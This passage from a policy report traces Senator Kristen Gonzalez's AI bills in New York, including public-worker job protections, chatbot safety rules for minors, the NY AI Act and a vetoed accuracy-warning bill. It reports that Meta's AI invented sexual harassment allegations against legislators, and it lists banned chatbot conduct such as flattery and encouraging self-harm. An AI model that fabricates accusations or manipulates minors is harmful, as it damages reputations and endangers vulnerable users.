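The law does not define "displacement" either. The word has a technical meaning elsewhere in section 80, which Counsel Stack reproduces in *Suspension or demotion upon the abolition or reduction of positions*. An employee whose post is abolished in a layoff may "displace" someone with less seniority in a lower-ranking post. Subdivision 10 seems to use the word more broadly, because it counts a cut in regular hours as partial displacement. It does not say whether an employee who moves to different work at the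 same grade and pay has been displaced.

The Manhattan Institute expects managers to respond to this uncertainty by avoiding AI in any work that touches employees' duties. A manager who reads the law too narrowly risks a legal dispute, while one who is too cautious faces no penalty. The prediction is reasonable, but the institute gives no example of an agency that has abandoned a system because of the law.

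The institute found no disputes brought under the statute in its search for court decisions and rulings by the Public Employment Relations Board (PERB), which hears disputes between public employers and unions. It notes that complaints to PERB are usually not public until the board decides them, often a year or more later. The job protections specify no penalty or enforcement body, so it is unclear whether a union should take a violation to PERB, to arbitration or to court.

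### The Nassau County dispute

In the best-known New York dispute over automated public work, CSEA's Nassau County local filed a charge with PERB against the county district attorney's office on 26 September 2025. The dispute did not involve the LOADinG Act. Newsday reported that support staff had spent ten years uploading police records, court outcomes and records of evidence disclosure, usually at night and for overtime pay. The union said "a robotic process" from the technology company SVAM was now doing this work. The office had paid SVAM more than $440,000 between August 2023 and June 2024.

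The union complained that the office had changed its members' work without the negotiation that bargaining law requires. It asked for an order telling the office to stop and for the wages its members had lost. *CSEA to county*, a union article by Bowie, reports that more than 200 people attended a "Rally Against the Bot" in October and calls the software a blatant violation of the contract. But the union's PERB complaint acknowledged that the contract did not expressly prohibit the system. The district attorney's office declined to comment, and the Manhattan Institute's 2026 account reports no outcome.

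Section 80(10) did not cover county employees when the union filed its charge. The Manhattan Institute says a similar charge could now rely on the statute as well, but that would depend on the software. A program that copied records between databases by fixed rules would be basic automation, and the job protections would not apply. If the program used a trained model to classify evidence, the union could argue that it was an AI system, because a misfiled document might affect a defendant's rights.

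The union's best claim would then be that the county had transferred duties its employees currently perform. Displacement would be harder to prove, because the law refers to a reduction in "the hours of non-overtime work" and the Nassau employees lost overtime. The union could reply that the clause also mentions "wages" and that lost overtime pay is a loss of wages.

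## Her other AI bills and her public case for regulation, 2024 to 2026

Most of Gonzalez's other AI bills regulate companies. Three sets of rules based on them have become law: limits on deepfakes in elections, safety duties for companion chatbots, and a ban on unsafe chatbot features for minors that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Her broadest bill, the New York AI Act, has passed the Senate twice but never the Assembly. In November 2026 Hochul vetoed another of her bills, which would have required AI systems to show users a warning that AI output may be wrong.

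### Election deepfakes and the first chatbot rules

New York enacted Gonzalez's FAIR Act in 2024 to regulate deepfakes (realistic fabricated media) in elections. In *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Statement and Response to House Republicans' Efforts* (2025), she named it as her bill and said it addressed the risk to voters trying to learn about candidates. Her City & State opinion article, *The window of opportunity for action on AI is closing* (2025), listed the act beside a ban on the use of facial recognition by the MTA, New York City's transit authority. She credited that ban to the state, and there is no sign that she sponsored it.

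Gonzalez also introduced her first chatbot bills in 2024. That year, Meta's AI platform invented sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators, including Gonzalez and Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). The two introduced a bill requiring accuracy warnings on generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content. Gonzalez also proposed making companies liable when a chatbot's misleading or harmful information caused a user financial loss or other demonstrable harm.

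Gonzalez (2025) said in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* that the 2025 state budget included provisions from both bills. The budget rules apply to companion chatbots, which companies design to keep users socially engaged. Operators must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and directing the user to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at least once a day and during chats that last more than three hours. The attorney general enforces the rules, and any penalties go to a suicide prevention fund. Although the announcement's title mentions liabilities, the rules it described did not let users claim damages, and Gonzalez kept sponsoring the liability bill separately.

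### The campaign against a federal ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a provision to a federal budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Gonzalez organised a letter opposing it, which 55 New York legislators signed, according to *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and 50+ New York State Legislators Sign Letter* (Gonzalez, 2025). She also wrote a longer public letter with legislators from six other states and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University.

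That letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, 2025), answered an article by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who had argued that a patchwork of state rules could slow American companies in their competition with China. Gonzalez and her colleagues replied that companies in both countries build similar models by similar methods and will end up roughly level, so the cost of regulation will not decide the competition. They also called the choice between one federal law and fifty state laws false, because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and blocking the states would leave almost no rules.

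The second reply is more persuasive because the House provision offered no federal standard to replace the state laws. The letter criticised Frazier and Thierer for giving no cost estimate but gave none itself. It called compliance trivial for trillion-dollar companies, but that does not help smaller companies, many of which Gonzalez's own bills would cover. The letter also argued that the ban would violate the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to Congress. It predicted that the ban's defenders would rely on Congress's power over interstate commerce, but responded only that years of lawsuits would follow.

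Congress did not enact the moratorium. In October 2026, ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it themselves.

### The New York AI Act

Gonzalez introduced the New York AI Act, S1169, on 8 January 2025. It would require companies to do much of what the LOADinG Act first required of state agencies. The bill covers "high-risk" systems, chiefly those that are a substantial factor in decisions about employment, education, housing, health care, finances or legal services. Companies that develop or use these systems would need to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination, undergo regular audits and have a programme for managing risks.

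The June 2025 version, the New York State Senate's *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025), required a company to give people at least five business days' notice before using AI in such a decision. They could opt out and have a person decide within 45 days. Those who did not opt out could appeal the result and have a person review it. People could sue for damages and legal fees over most violations. Companies could not retaliate against employees who reported suspected violations to the attorney general, and had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

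The Senate passed this version on 12 June 2025, but it died in the Assembly and returned to the Senate in January 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169*.

Gonzalez held a hearing on high-risk uses of AI in the private sector on 15 January 2026. The witnesses included unions, civil rights groups, technology trade associations and the property company Zillow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, said that a system with 98% accuracy is still wrong 2% of the time, and that much of AI governance is about handling those errors. Senator John Liu said industry witnesses supported the bill's aims but feared it would stifle innovation. He was more impressed by a scholar who compared regulation to the brakes that allowed cars to go faster.

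Gonzalez took a harder line on the companies. In the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Holds Legislative Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she said industry wanted "a wait and see approach" and the state had to act before harm occurred. She also said experts had testified that the bill would not stifle innovation. The announcement quoted two academics but none of the industry witnesses. In May she released a report summarising the testimony, with feedback on the bill from industry, labour and academics.

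The Business Council, which lobbies for New York employers, opposed the bill in an April 2026 memorandum, *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)*. It objected most strongly to private lawsuits. If a company asked a court to dismiss such a suit, the court would have to presume that the company had broken the law and caused the harm. The company could overcome that presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence", and an audit alone would not be enough. The council called this "guilty until proven innocent". That goes too far, because the presumption would let a case continue without deciding who won it. Still, a company would have to produce strong evidence at a stage when defendants normally need none.

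Gonzalez's amended version of 29 May 2026 addressed part of this criticism. It removed the private right of action and left enforcement to the attorney general, who could seek up to $25,000 per violation from a developer and $10,000 from a company using a system. The presumption stayed, but it would now apply in the attorney general's cases. Some private suits might still be possible, because the bill still treats a failure to take reasonable care against discrimination as a violation of New York's Human Rights Law, which generally allows individuals to sue. Companies could use their own employees as auditors if an outside audit would cost more than 1% of the company's value.

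The amendment also replaced the opt-out with a requirement for meaningful human review of "each consequential decision" a company makes with a high-risk system. The bill defines that review in nearly the same words as the 2024 act, but it would settle the question that troubled the former tax officials by requiring a person to review every decision.

If a landlord used a model to screen rental applications, the 2025 version would have let an applicant ask in advance for a human decision and sue if the landlord refused. The 2026 version would require the landlord to disclose the model at the start and have a trained person review every decision. A rejected applicant could still appeal for a further human review, but would depend on the attorney general to enforce these rights.

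The 2026 version exempts state and local government and the public universities, and it drops law enforcement from the list of covered decisions. Gonzalez has argued that the state should meet a high standard itself before it regulates companies. But if the bill passed now, a private lender would have to review its model's decisions, while a state agency using a similar model to award benefits would not, because the legislature repealed the part of the LOADinG Act that required it.

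The Senate passed the amended bill on 3 June 2026 and sent it to the Assembly the same day. BillTrack50's *NY S01169* lists no later action. The legislature adjourned that week.

### Chatbots that give professional advice

Gonzalez introduced S7263 in April 2025 to make companies liable for chatbots that act as licensed professionals. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026), she pointed out that New York already punishes people who practise certain professions without a licence or pretend to have one. Someone who poses as a doctor and gives advice that makes a patient ill can face criminal charges, and she wanted the same standard for a chatbot that invents a medical licence.

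The bill went further than that example. It would have barred "substantive" responses that would amount to unlicensed practice if a human gave them (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). A chatbot that told a tenant how to answer an eviction notice might therefore have broken the rule even if it never claimed to be a lawyer. Whoever owned, operated or deployed the chatbot would have been liable. A hospital that offered patients a chatbot built on another company's model would have been liable, for example, but a developer that had only licensed the model to the hospital would not.

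Users could have sued for their actual losses, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful, according to the law firm Dechert. The company would have had to tell users clearly that they were dealing with AI, but this notice would not have protected it from liability. Dechert noted that the bill covered many professions at once, unlike the Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee laws it was compared with. A drawback of that breadth is that a company facing lawsuits might block legal or medical questions altogether, including those from people who cannot afford a professional. Gonzalez said in the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026) that people deserve "real care from real people".

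Her committee approved S7263 on 25 February 2026, and it reached the Senate floor in March. The Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June without passing it, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*.

At the February meeting the committee also approved her bill S933, which would establish a chief AI officer for the state and define the officer's powers. ITS already employs someone with that title, so the bill would write an existing post into law. There is no report that Hochul has signed it.

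### The ban on unsafe chatbot features for minors

S9051 had more success. Gonzalez developed it with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, and announced it in January 2026. Both houses passed it unanimously in early June, the Assembly a day after the Senate, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Hochul signed it on 28 October.

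In arguing for the bill, Gonzalez cited the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. In May she introduced his mother, Maria Raine, on the Senate floor. Gonzalez argued that companies had profited from releasing chatbots to children without adequate protection.

The law reaches well beyond products sold as companions. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. That includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. It lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature, under which a chatbot may not, with a user under 18:

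- suggest that it is human, alive or has emotions;
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- present opinions as its own, flatter the user or raise the user's emotions unprompted;
- use health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before;
- encourage suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse;
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help;
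- produce sexually explicit material.

The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship. The law exempts systems that businesses use internally, as well as chatbots for customer service, research or technical help if they cannot respond on other topics.

A company may offer the restricted features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a known minor. It therefore cannot avoid the law by not asking users' ages, and adults who do not complete an age check do not get the features either. A user's own statement about their age counts only if they claim to be under 18. Companies must offer more than one method of checking, including one that either does not require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires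 them to keep it.

In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, said it was "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The bill's text supports her point. A homework assistant that praises a weak essay might be flattering the student. A chatbot suggesting recipes could not take into account an allergy a fifteen-year-old mentioned the day before, although remembering it would be safer. The attorney general can issue rules to clarify such cases, but companies have only about two months between the signing and the start date.

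California's September 2026 law requires companies to assess their chatbots' risks to children and submit to independent audits, whereas New York's mainly prohibits particular behaviour. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country, but his organisation helped develop it.

The bill as Gonzalez introduced it also let affected users sue, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. The final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek damages, up to $25,000 per violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

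### Data centres

In 2026, Gonzalez extended her AI agenda to data centres. With Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles, she led a bill, S9144, that would stop New York from issuing data centre permits for three years. The state had more than 130 data centres in operation. Supporters wanted time to deal with the centres' demand for electricity and water, their noise and their effect on utility bills, according to the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymembers Steve Otis and Michaelle Solages* (2026).

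Hochul imposed a temporary moratorium on large data centres that year without waiting for legislation. The legislature approved a stricter one, which technology companies strongly opposed. *Kristen Gonzalez and the fight to regulate AI* (Lisa, 2026) reported that Gonzalez toured data centres around the state. In October she publicly urged Hochul to sign the chatbot and data centre bills. Hochul had not acted on the stricter moratorium by 23 November, Campbell reported, and has until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

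### The veto of accuracy warnings

In 2026 the legislature almost unanimously passed the warning bill that Gonzalez and Vanel had first proposed after Meta's false allegations. The bill required the owner, operator or licensee of a generative AI system to display a clear notice that its output "may be inaccurate". ChatGPT already shows such a warning. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, has one in its terms of service but not on the screen where users type questions.

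Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026. She wrote that it was "inflexible" and would have applied to artistic or expressive work not meant to be factual, which might violate constitutional free speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies had lobbied against the bill on constitutional grounds. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied Hochul on it.

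Her objection makes sense for a program that generates film scenes, where viewers would learn little from a warning about accuracy. It is weaker for chatbots that answer factual questions, the use that prompted the bill. A version limited to factual uses might satisfy both sides. Vanel said he had tried to make the wording flexible enough for different platforms and hoped to reach a compromise with the governor in 2027.

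### Workers and catastrophic risk

Gonzalez mostly stresses harms that AI is already causing or could cause soon. In her City & State article she wrote that AI tools were evaluating job applications, insurance coverage and mortgages, and that people rarely had meaningful recourse when the tools made mistakes. She considered people with disabilities and people of colour most at risk from bias and inaccuracy. She also acknowledged benefits, such as assistive technology, and sponsored a grant programme for AI education in schools and community groups that lack resources.

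Gonzalez wants workers to share in the gains from AI. In May 2026 she said that large technology companies had benefited from it while "everyday people have paid the price". Her main legislation on jobs covers public employees. For private employers, she promoted Senator Michelle Hinchey's Workforce Stabilization Act in the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package* (2025). The act would require certain businesses to assess the impact of their AI. By January 2026 Hinchey was urging colleagues to pass a different bill, the AI Labor Information Act.

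The same package included Senator Andrew Gounardes's RAISE Act, a bill on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The legislature passed it in 2025, and Hochul signed a follow-up law in March 2026 that created an office to oversee developers' transparency and reporting, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. Gounardes has since proposed a stronger version with licensed safety examiners and risk assessments every 90 days. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reported in November that that version was still in the Senate Rules Committee.

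Gonzalez has supported this work but has not made catastrophic risk central to her own case. In a 2025 letter, she and other legislators listed such risk among voters' worries and objected that the federal moratorium would block laws making AI companies liable for catastrophic damage they helped cause. She did not say in the letter how likely she thought such a catastrophe was.
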